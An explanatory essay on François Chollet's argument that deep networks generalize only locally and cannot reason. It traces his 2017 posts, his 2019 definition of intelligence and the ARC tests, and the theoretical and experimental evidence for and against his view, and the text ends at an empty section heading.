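# François Chollet's argument that deep learning cannot reason

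## What Chollet argued in 2017

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that trains deep networks, which are models with many layers. Each layer uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to transform the output of the layer before it. In July 2017, François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the Keras software library for building such networks, published two blog posts on what he saw as their limits. He argued that a deep network works only on inputs close to its training data, that it cannot reason, and that AI would need models more like ordinary computer programs.

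Chollet published his criticism in *The limitations of deep learning* and his proposals in *The future of deep learning*, both on the Keras Blog. Both posts are signed "May 2017", but his website gives their publication dates as 17 and 18 July. He adapted them from chapter 9, the last chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, which Manning published in December 2017. He was writing for practitioners and skipped the basics, which the book's third edition explains for beginners.

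### How a deep network works

A deep network handles only numbers, so its input has to become a list of numbers, or vector. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, becomes a list of 784 brightness values. One can read that list as the coordinates of a single point in a space of 784 dimensions. A basic layer moves the point. It multiplies the vector x by a table of weights W, adds a further list of weights b, and replaces every negative result with zero:

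output = max(0, Wx + b)

Geometrically, the multiplication rotates, stretches or skews the space, and the addition shifts it. Without replacing negative numbers with zero, stacking layers would be useless. Two layers in a row would give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), the same form as a single layer. Replacing the negative numbers lets a long chain of layers bend the space in very complicated ways.

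The weights start out as small random numbers. Training then repeatedly takes a batch of examples with known answers, runs the network on them, computes the loss (a measure of how far the outputs are from the answers), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example with a single weight. At a value of 0.3 the loss is 0.5; at 0.35 it rises to 0.6, and at 0.25 it drops to 0.4, so the weight should go down. Testing each weight this way would take far too long in a network with billions of them. Gradient descent uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for all the weights at once, and changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the loss to be differentiable, meaning roughly that a small change in a weight produces a small, predictable change in the loss.

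Chollet's explanation of how a network can handle pictures that were not in its training data has more to do with the data than with the network. There are 256 to the power of 784 possible pictures of the size above, far more than there are atoms in the universe, and very few of them look like digits. A slightly altered digit is still recognizable, and any digit can be turned into any other through a series of small changes, with every picture along the way still looking like a digit. The digits form a thin, curved region of a high-dimensional space, called a data manifold. *Deep Learning with Python* states the manifold hypothesis, which is that all natural data lie on such manifolds, including faces, voices and even language. A network that has approximated the manifold can handle a new digit by interpolation, relating it to the training examples around it. The examples therefore have to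 cover the manifold densely, especially near the boundaries between classes.

Chollet compares the process to uncrumpling a ball of paper. In the textbook's version, a red sheet and a blue sheet are crumpled together. The ball is the input data, and each sheet is a class. Each layer corresponds to one movement of the fingers, and the trained network corresponds to the full sequence of movements that flattens the sheets and separates the colours. The paper cannot be torn, because the mapping must be continuous.

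### The argument and the tasks out of reach

Chollet's reasoning in the first post runs as follows:

1. Gradient descent can train only a differentiable model, so the mapping from inputs to outputs must be smooth and continuous.
2. Such a model can only map one data manifold onto another. For this to succeed, a learnable continuous mapping between them must exist, and the training examples must sample it densely.
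3. Most of the programs that one might want a model to learn do not meet these conditions.
4. Adding layers and training data does not change the conditions, so scaling up current techniques can only "superficially palliate" the problem.

Gradient descent needs smoothness in the weights, while Chollet's argument concerns smoothness in the inputs. The difference matters little for the networks he describes, because multiplication and addition are continuous in both.

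Chollet makes two claims about "most programs" in the same sentence, and they need different evidence. The first, about representation, is that for many tasks no network of practical size would do the job. The second, about learning, is that even if a suitable network exists, gradient descent may not find it, because the mapping may be too complex or the right data may not be available. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already cited the theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function to any accuracy if the layer is large enough. The theorem does not establish whether training will find that function. The claim about representation therefore depends heavily on the words "of practical size", and Chollet does not estimate that size.

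He later put more weight on the difficulty of learning. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a large network could in theory solve any problem, given a dense enough sampling of inputs and outputs, but that "dense" might mean ten thousand examples or many trillions. This claim about how much data a network needs is much weaker than the post's statement that networks are "very limited in what they can represent".

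The post is concrete about what deep networks could not do. Suppose, Chollet writes, that someone collected hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions written by product managers, each paired with the source code that engineers had written to match. A deep network trained on all of it still could not read a new description and produce the codebase. He puts the following out of reach "no matter how much data" the network receives:

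- programming, as in the codebase example
- applying the scientific method
- long-term planning
- algorithmic manipulation of data

Chollet makes a milder claim about sorting, saying that learning a sorting algorithm with a deep network is "tremendously difficult". In the 2019 interview he explained that the network has to learn what the sorted version of each particular list looks like, whereas a programmer can write two nested loops that sort any list.

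It is not entirely clear how firmly he meant this. When he introduces the codebase example, he refers to "current deep learning techniques" and human-annotated data, but he drops both qualifications a few sentences later in his general statement about reasoning. The passage on scale again refers to "current" techniques, and VentureBeat's *Understanding the limits of deep learning*, a press report from around the same time, also describes him warning about "today's" methods. On a narrow reading, he was describing the networks of 2017, but the argument from continuity would apply to any model trained by gradient descent. The third edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, from 2025, keeps that argument almost word for word, but its discussion of limitations replaces the codebase example with the addition of two numbers.

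Neither post reports an experiment, but Chollet had co-written a paper with a related one a few months earlier. *HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) gathered some 2.2 million statements from 11,400 computer-checked proofs and tested whether neural networks could tell which statements had been useful in the final proof. Half had been, so guessing would score 50%. A minimal model that looked only at which symbols occurred reached 71%, and the best networks reached 83%. But the networks scored no better when they were shown the theorem being proved, or when they were given a component designed to exploit the order of the symbols. Whether a step is useful depends on what one is trying to prove, so the researchers concluded that the networks were matching short runs of symbols and doing no logical reasoning. They called for models that can reason, or for systems that combine deep learning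 with explicit search.

The result fits the thesis well but gives it only limited support. The models were small baselines, each trained in a few hours on a single graphics processor, and Kaliszyk and colleagues themselves describe them as fairly weak. Their failure is little evidence of what larger or differently designed networks could learn.

### Local and extreme generalization

Chollet says deep networks perform local generalization, meaning they can handle new inputs only if those inputs are very close to the training data. He says people are capable of extreme generalization, meaning they can adapt to situations they have never experienced, using very little or no new data. He attributes this ability to abstract models of the world, which let people imagine and compare possible futures.

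Chollet illustrates the contrast between deep networks and people with two thought experiments. In the first, a deep network learning the right launch parameters to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to sample the possibilities densely, whereas human engineers work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. Chollet says this example applies to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as well as to learning from labelled examples. The second thought experiment is crossing a city on foot. A network controlling a human body would have to die many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars, and would have to relearn most of what it knew in a new city, whereas a person learns to avoid cars without dying.

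The comparison is somewhat uneven. The network starts with no prior knowledge, while the engineers draw on centuries of physics and the pedestrian on a childhood of experience. Chollet acknowledges the role of experience in the second post, where he attributes people's quick grasp of a new video game partly to the many games they have played before. A fairer comparison would hold prior knowledge fixed. He took up this problem in 2019, when he proposed a definition of intelligence and the ARC tests.

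In an interview with TOPBOTS, Chollet gave an example that is easier to turn into an experiment, which he credits to Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious. It uses captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A network trained on one type of distortion can read it better than people do, but when the distortion changes, the network fails and people can still read the letters. Chollet argues that this is because people have an abstract model of the letter, while the network compares the picture with those in its training data.

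In the first post, Chollet also warns against anthropomorphism. People readily attribute beliefs and understanding to things (a smiley face drawn on a rock makes the rock "happy"), so when a network generates a sensible caption for a photograph, they assume it understands the scene. His counterexample is a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a slight change invisible to people. An input designed to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example.

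Goodfellow and colleagues had described a quick way to make them. For each pixel one computes the direction of change that would increase the network's error, and then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in its own direction:

altered image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

In their demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit picture can record. Shifting any one pixel this much has little effect, but a picture has so many pixels that the effects add up to a large change in the output.

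Chollet treats the panda as evidence that deep networks are brittle and that their mapping differs deeply from human perception. That seems right, but the panda is weaker evidence for a limit on what networks can represent. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided", because deep networks can at least represent functions that resist such alterations, though ordinary training does not require them to learn such functions. When they added adversarial examples to the training of a network that read handwritten digits, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The panda also complicates the word "local". The altered picture is extremely close to a normal photograph pixel by pixel, and the network still gets it wrong. Closeness in Chollet's sense therefore has to mean closeness along the data manifold, which is much harder to measure.

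### The remedy in the second post

Chollet calls the second post "completely speculative". He says he shares its predictions because he finds them interesting and useful to act on, and that he does not expect all of them to come true. He says they apply to every form of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, because the source of the labels and the form of the training loop are not fundamentally important.

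His main proposal is to make models more like programs. He begins with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the state, from each step to the next. He concedes that these are "a bit more than a mere geometric transformation" because they apply the transformation repeatedly inside a loop. He still considers them extremely limited because a programmer has fixed the loop in advance, each step is differentiable, and the only memory is a point in a continuous space. But his concession means that the description of a deep network as a chain of continuous transformations does not fully cover a network that runs in a loop and reuses its own results.

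Chollet would extend the idea much further, to networks that could combine a large set of programming primitives as needed, including loops, if-branches, variables, sorting operators, lists, graphs and long-term storage on disk. Geometric modules would supply intuition and pattern recognition, and algorithmic modules would supply reasoning, search and abstraction. His early example of this blend is AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by the AI company DeepMind. Its programmers wrote the search through possible moves by hand, and only the modules that evaluated positions and suggested moves learned from data. He suggests that in future systems every part might be learned.

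A related idea is program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, often a set of input-output examples. Program synthesis and machine learning both start from examples and look for something that will work on new inputs, but machine learning usually adjusts the weights of a fixed network, while program synthesis searches through discrete pieces of source code. Chollet expected a wave of renewed interest within a few years. The field was still small. In 2019, the only real-world application he could name was Flash Fill, an Excel feature that uses a few examples from the user to format cells such as dates.

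He also predicted that researchers would combine the two fields by generating neural networks augmented with loops and other algorithmic primitives, rather than programs in a general-purpose language. He wrote that this "should be far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code".

Models of this kind would need new training methods. Backpropagation computes the slope that training follows, layer by layer. It cannot train a program full of if-branches as a whole, because each branch switches abruptly from one outcome to another and leaves no smooth slope. Chollet listed genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and certain reinforcement learning methods as existing ways to train non-differentiable systems. Gradient descent would still train the differentiable parts. He also expected automatic search to design network architectures, which engineers in 2017 still tuned largely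 by hand.

The last element is a shared library of subroutines. Software engineers package solutions to common problems, such as sending web requests from Python, so that others can reuse them. Chollet wanted learning systems to do the same. A system that developed similar subroutines for several tasks would store one general version in the library, which is what he means by abstraction in the second post. Given a new task, it would assemble a model from the stored parts using very little data. He thought that a system with experience of thousands of earlier tasks could reach some form of extreme generalization, and that one could regard it as an artificial general intelligence.

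## How the argument became a definition of intelligence and a test

Chollet's 2017 posts distinguished local from extreme generalization but offered no way to measure either. A high score on a known task doesn't show that a system generalizes far, because its developers may have programmed in the solution or collected so many training examples that little in the test is new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes both as ways to "buy" skill. He likens a deep network to a locality-sensitive hashtable, a lookup table that groups similar inputs and returns the answer stored with them. With enough entries, such a table could become very skilled at any one task but would still be useless for inputs very different from those it stores.

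### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew beforehand (its priors), what it met in training (its experience), and how far the tasks go beyond that training (their generalization difficulty). The paper also adds two levels to the posts' scale of generalization. The lowest level is no generalization, where nothing is uncertain, as with a sorting algorithm proved correct. Broad generalization falls between local and extreme generalization, and is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee.

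The sorting algorithm is placed there because its programmer did the generalizing, even though Chollet had often praised such programs for working on any list. In the 2019 sense, intelligence belongs to the process that produces a program, and the finished program has only skill.

The paper gives a formula for a system that has to reach a set level of skill on each task. Without the labels for the system itself, it reads:

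I = average over T of [ ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ p(C) · GD(T,C) / (P(T) + E(T,C)) ]

- I is the system's intelligence over the chosen range of tasks, and T is one of those tasks.
- θ(T) is the level of skill required on the task, and ω(T) is a weight for how much the assessor values it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that brings the system to the required level. p(C) is its probability, and Σ adds up the results for all such curricula.
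- GD(T,C) is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the training nor the system's initial knowledge supplies.
- P(T) stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has at the start.
- E(T,C) stands for experience, the relevant information that the system receives in training, measured against the size of the solution. It counts only what is new to the system at each step.

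Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, each through a single curriculum. The first has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25. The second has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.7), or about 0.42. Their test scores would be equal, but by the formula the first is three times as intelligent on this task.

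Nobody can do this calculation for a real system. Generalization difficulty, priors and experience all depend on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general procedure can compute that length. The test Chollet published with the paper is therefore a practical substitute for the formula. Chollet designed it to measure skill while keeping priors and experience small and similar for everyone who takes it.

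### The puzzles

Chollet called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It was later renamed ARC-AGI, and its first generation is now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a first concrete attempt to measure intelligence as Chollet defined it in 2019. It has 1,000 tasks, each with its own logic. Each task has at least two demonstrations, usually about three, that pair an input grid with an output grid. The test-taker works out the rule and then draws the output for a new input. Grids are at most 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs receive as digits. The original rules allowed three attempts per test input, and the current ones allow two.

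In one task in the 2019 paper, each input grid contains only a red object and a blue object. In the output, the blue object is in the same place and the red one has moved towards it until they touch. To solve the task, a person has to see the coloured cells as two objects, notice which one moved, and work out what determined its direction and where it stopped. If the red object in a test grid filled columns 2 and 3, and the blue one filled columns 8 and 9 of the same rows, the answer would have red in columns 6 and 7. An answer gets credit only if every cell is right.

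The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire by about the age of four. It includes the idea of an object, simple physics such as contact, the idea that things can have goals, counting, and basic geometry. The tasks don't use language because, according to ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the test, English would disadvantage people who do not speak it and any AI that had not trained on large amounts of text. Chollet limited the test to core knowledge to address the unequal prior knowledge in his moon-landing example. To limit preparation, he published 400 easier tasks for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and kept 200 hidden. Only scores on 100 fully private tasks count as official records.

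People find the puzzles fairly easy, though scores vary with who takes them. *ARC Prize 2024* mentions two people who scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks. LeGris and Vong (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people on the public tasks and found average scores of 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the harder evaluation set. For 99% of the evaluation tasks, at least one of the about ten people assigned to the task solved it.

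Machines did far worse. The first public contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the contest had a $20,000 prize pool and drew 913 teams. The winner used program synthesis and no deep learning. *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (Chollet, 2023) describes the method as an exhaustive search through combinations of up to four operations from a hand-written list of 142. It solved 20.6% of the hidden tasks. The list allows about 400 million sequences of four operations, and each additional operation multiplies that number by 142, so the method could not simply be extended to more complicated puzzles.

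No deep-learning entry in that contest scored above 1%. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released the same year, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when researchers gave it the puzzles directly. By late 2023, Chollet put the best large language models' scores at 5–10%, against about 30% for basic program synthesis. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up these models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC score by any method rose only to about 34%.

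These figures come from different sets of tasks, and Chollet and colleagues suspect that the sets differ in difficulty. But the gap between people and language models was much too large for a difference in difficulty to explain.

### Language models as stores of programs

A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained to predict the next token, or piece of text, and it generates text one token at a time. By 2023, LLMs were outscoring most students on many exams. This looked like strong evidence against the 2017 argument, but Chollet replied that the exams measured skill rather than intelligence.

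*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) sets out Chollet's account of how an LLM works. In this account, training gives the model a very large number of small programs, each a function from patterns of input tokens to patterns of output tokens. With unlimited memory, the model could keep them all in a lookup table, but its memory is limited, so it has to compress them by building new programs from pieces of old ones. This lets it generalize a little. A prompt works like a database query. The model retrieves one or more programs and applies them to the input. If no program fits, the model fails, however simple the problem is.

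The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet in June 2024, joined for part of the conversation by Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. In the interview, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, Chollet separates two things that people call reasoning. One is retrieving a known template and filling in new values. The other is assembling a new program on the spot for a problem that no stored template fits. Patel gave the example of a school problem in which one-fifth of a class of 30 pupils are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and the task is to find how many are some other age (30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11). Models were then solving about 95% of such problems. Chollet called this memorization, because the same template works whatever the numbers are.

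Chollet used the account to explain why larger models kept scoring higher. A larger model trained on more text holds more programs, so it can answer more exam questions. This restates the 2017 claim about scale, except that Chollet now expected scaling to keep making models more skilled and useful. He denied only that it would produce general intelligence.

His evidence was a set of simple problems that LLMs could solve only in familiar versions. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to Chollet, LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same. In another problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, and models gave it reliably only for common values. He concluded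 that an LLM's performance depends "purely on task familiarity", not on the task's complexity.

The examples show that familiarity mattered a great deal, but "purely" is an overstatement. In his own 2023 slides, Chollet reported that GPT-4 scored 59% on multiplying three-digit numbers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of such numbers, so the model is unlikely to have simply stored that many answers. Elsewhere, he allowed for this by placing LLMs partway along a scale from isolated facts to general procedures.

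Patel's best counterexample was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a dictionary and grammar book in its prompt. Chollet said he would assume that it had found the necessary template in its vast training data. But he could say the same of almost any success, and Patel complained that whenever models dealt with novelty, Chollet called it interpolation. When Patel asked why a model forced to compress its programs should not reach ever higher levels of generalization, Chollet answered that it was still "a big parametric curve" and so could only generalize locally. This repeated his 2017 argument without adding new evidence.

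Chollet's case therefore depended heavily on ARC, where he thought no template would fit. Patel suggested that LLMs might fail because they received the grids as strings of digits. Chollet replied that an LLM fine-tuned on some of the tasks could solve small variations of them, so it could read the grids and encode the solutions. If so, the failure on ARC had little to do with what networks can represent. The dispute was now about what they could learn, and especially whether they could adapt to new tasks.

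Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new. Patel asked whether an LLM that scored 80% on ARC within a year would mean that AI was on track for general intelligence. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, provided that nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test.

In the same interview he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by "probably like 5-10 years", because it had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and because the excitement about LLMs had drawn money and people away from other ideas. Only the second complaint assumes that he was right about the limits of LLMs. He offered no calculation for the figure, which is best read as an expression of frustration.

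Chollet made the same argument in his keynote at the AGI-24 conference in August 2024, *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction*. He distinguished two kinds of abstraction, which he and Knoop explain in their notes. Value-centric abstraction means grouping things by how close they are on a continuous scale, and Chollet thinks LLMs are very good at it. Program-centric abstraction means finding the same structure in different programs, which is the idea behind the shared library he proposed in 2017. He still wanted to combine the two, now with program search as the outer structure and deep networks guiding the choice of branches to try.

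Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize to encourage such work on 11 June 2024, the day the interview came out, with a prize pool of more than $1 million. The first team to reach 85% on the private tasks and publish its method would win a grand prize, announced as $500,000 and later listed as $600,000. Entries had 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, with no internet access. As Patel pointed out, these limits kept out the largest models, so the main contest could not show what scale alone would achieve. The organizers ran a second leaderboard for commercial models.

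### Whether ARC measures general intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper lists several weaknesses in ARC, including "Test validity is not established." Nobody had shown that ARC scores predicted how well a system would adapt to other tasks.

Some critics doubt the definition behind the test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. A more damaging objection is that ARC covers too little even if the definition is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so failing them shows a real gap. The paper calls this reply reasonable, and it is, but it only addresses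 failure, and a system could pass because it is good at grid puzzles and little else.

Chollet and colleagues later found that 49% of the private tasks in the 2020 contest had been solved by at least one entry, and that these entries all used variations on brute-force program search. They concluded that much of ARC-AGI-1 carried no useful signal about general intelligence. They also worried about reuse of the same 100 private tasks, because the contests had reported some 10,000 scores on them and each score could leak a little information about the answers.

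These admissions are in tension with another claim in the same report, that slow progress on ARC from 2020 to early 2024 reflected a lack of progress towards general intelligence. That conclusion follows only if ARC is a good measure of general intelligence. LLMs improved greatly at other tasks in those years, and a critic could just as well conclude that ARC failed to measure some of the progress.

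It is also hard to tell how a system earned a high score. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which developers generate grid patterns in bulk and pay people to mark the ones that fit core knowledge. A model trained on the results might pass, but people would have done much of the reasoning. Chollet similarly told Patel that "with enough scale, you can always cheat." Someone could write hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand, use software to turn them into hundreds of millions, and rely on some of them resembling the hidden ones.

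Something close to this had already happened by the time of the interview. A team led by Jack Cole had reached about 35% with a small LLM of 240 million weights, trained on millions of generated puzzles. The team also briefly trained the model on each new task's demonstrations, and Chollet said that without this step such a model scored only 1–2%. He welcomed the step as a form of program synthesis and a remedy for one of the main limitations of LLMs, that they normally stop learning once training ends. He still objected to the millions of practice puzzles, since a five-year-old needs no such practice.

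Chollet's formula would count practice for the test as experience and give the system a lower score for it, but ARC scoring makes no such adjustment. The test can therefore stand in for his definition only while developers have done little to prepare for it, and a million-dollar prize gave them a strong reason to prepare.

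## The case that networks can learn to reason

Mathematics and small experiments can test most premises of the 2017 argument more directly than ARC scores can, and they provide the best evidence against it.

### Continuity and discrete rules

Chollet argued in 2017 that a continuous mapping cannot express most programs. But the inputs to a discrete rule are separate points, and a continuous function can take any values at those points as long as it changes gradually in between. Take XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. With r(z) = max(0, z), as in an ordinary layer, a tiny network computes it exactly:

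XOR(x, y) = r(x + y) − 2r(x + y − 1)

This gives 0 − 0 = 0 for two 0s, 1 − 0 = 1 for a single 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 for two 1s. An input of 0.5 would give a meaningless answer, but a bit is always 0 or 1.

A loop extends the rule to strings of any length, using the same few weights. The parity of a string is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s. To find it, start with p = 0, read the bits one at a time, and replace p with XOR(p, next bit). For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, p becomes 1, 1, 0 and finally 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Nobody trained this network, so the example shows only what networks can represent.

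Real networks calculate with small rounding errors, which this loop would carry from step to step. An LLM generating text also runs in a loop, but at each step it chooses one token from a fixed list, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. An error too small to change the choice disappears. Each pass through the network is still a chain of continuous transformations, as Chollet described, but the whole process of generating text is not, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Chollet had objected in 2017 that a recurrent network's only memory was a point in a continuous space. An LLM can also use the text it has written as memory, and that text consists of discrete symbols.

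### What transformers can compute

Almost all LLMs are transformers, deep networks in which each position in the text can use information from other positions through attention. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can carry out only a fixed number of successive steps of computation, however long its input.

This is a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a long list of swaps between cups. A person follows the ball from swap to swap. A network with a fixed number of layers probably cannot do this for lists of every length, whatever its weights. The task is easy with a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out and reads back before answering. The model can then write down the ball's position after each swap.

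Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class known as TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the five cups |
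| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using simple logic gates and majority-vote gates. It includes parity, because such circuits can count. It probably excludes the cups problem and the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, though these exclusions rest on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept.

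In the proof for the last two rows, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. To read a cell of the tape, it has to look back to the machine's last visit to that cell, which requires checking whether two positions are equal. Attention computes averages, so at step i the position x is available only as x/i, and two visits to the same cell give different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore form the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scale it to length 1. The scaling cancels i, so two such vectors are identical only if their positions are equal.

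The construction assumes an idealized form of attention and a slightly unusual way of normalizing each layer's input. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

Later work has refined the picture. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) includes the finding that a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Merrill and Sabharwal on transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Such a network can run finite-state machines and find routes without writing anything down, if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length. These abilities therefore depend on repeated computation, and writing out intermediate steps is one way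 to provide it.

The theory supports part of Chollet's claim about representation. For some problems, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot answer correctly in a single pass for inputs of every length, however much data it is trained on. But this limit disappears when the network can use its own output as further input, as every LLM can.

Chollet has since made chain of thought an important part of his own account. In *Deep Learning with Python* he treats it as a kind of test-time adaptation, his term for methods by which a system uses the information in a new task to reason or learn while working on it. One kind is test-time training, in which the system adjusts some of its weights using the task's examples. The other is search through possible solutions, which may be computer programs or chains of reasoning. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a chain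 of thought as a program written in natural language, and consider its development as important as that of the transformer.

This lets him accept the theorems and keep his claim about static networks, but the claim now covers much less than it seemed to in 2017. It applies to networks that answer in one pass with frozen weights, which is only one way of using deep learning.

### Whether training finds the algorithm

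The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but Chollet holds that gradient descent cannot find discrete algorithms. In 2025, he traced this view to his theorem-proving work with Christian Szegedy, which produced HolStep.

Chollet's example in *Deep Learning with Python* is addition. He writes that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums written out as digits will become very accurate but still make occasional mistakes. In his view, it never learns to carry and guesses by interpolating between sums it has seen.

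Small transformers can learn to add ten-digit numbers accurately. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a leaderboard for the smallest transformer that adds two such numbers with at least 99% accuracy. One category is for weights that people set by hand, which tests whether a transformer can represent addition, and another is for weights found by a general training method, which tests whether it can learn addition. The smallest network in the first category has 10 weights, and the smallest in the second has 62. Both got every test sum right. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained network with 57 weights, all learned from random starting values. It answered all 10,010 test sums correctly.

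There are 10²⁰ possible pairs of ten-digit inputs, so training could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Similar sums are also an unreliable guide to the answer, since adding 1 instead of 0 to 9,999,999,999 changes every digit of the result. It is hard to see how a network could get such sums right by interpolation in any ordinary sense.

Still, Zarechnev's experiments show why Chollet might expect training to fail. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to nine, which happens in one random column out of ten. A carry that starts in the last column and passes through the other nine therefore occurs less than once in two billion random sums, so random training data would almost never include one. With an earlier mix of examples, only about one training run in ten succeeded with 75 weights. After Zarechnev added many more sums with long carries and phased them out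 on a fixed schedule, all three runs succeeded with 74 weights.

As Chollet says, a network can fail to learn the right algorithm even when it is able to represent it, but better training data can change that. Zarechnev gave the network considerable help by writing the numbers with the last digit first, starting with small numbers, and designing the network around the task. The test also only went up to ten digits, so it doesn't show that the network learned a procedure for numbers of any length.

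Other researchers have looked inside trained networks to see what they learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of order or size, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorized these pairs while failing on the rest. Much later, it became almost perfect on the pairs left out of training, a change known as grokking.

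Nanda and colleagues found that the network had placed the numbers around circles. On one such circle, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many turns the full set of numbers makes. The network combined the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of a + b, using the identities taught in school trigonometry. It then gave each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form:

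cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine is largest when c is the correct answer, and the wrap-around at 113 needs no separate step because a full turn leads back to the start. The network used several values of k at once, which made the correct answer easier to distinguish from nearby numbers.

This algorithm is geometric, so it closely matches Chollet's description of a deep network, but it contradicts his conclusion that such a network is poorly suited to discrete rules. He could fairly reply that 30% of all possible inputs is a dense sample, but that reply doesn't work for ten-digit addition. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* also found an organized procedure for that task inside a trained one-layer network, which computes each digit separately and in parallel.

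Multiplication provides better evidence for Chollet. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell as problems required longer chains of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal cite this result as a sign of the limits they study. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved almost all new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but almost none of the larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations seen in training, which is very close to Chollet's view.

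Yuntian Deng and colleagues then got much further with a far smaller model, GPT-2 Small, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). They trained it with the intermediate steps written out, and gradually removed them until it had to give the answer directly. It multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training failed beyond four digits. The network had been able to represent the calculation all along, so the failure came from the training. This supports Chollet's distinction between what a network can represent and what it can learn, but it is evidence against treating the difficulty as a fixed property of gradient descent.

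*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can produce step-by-step reasoning that carries over to longer problems. Such proofs cover simplified tasks and don't establish that an ordinary LLM will learn a given algorithm from ordinary text.

### Interpolation in high dimensions

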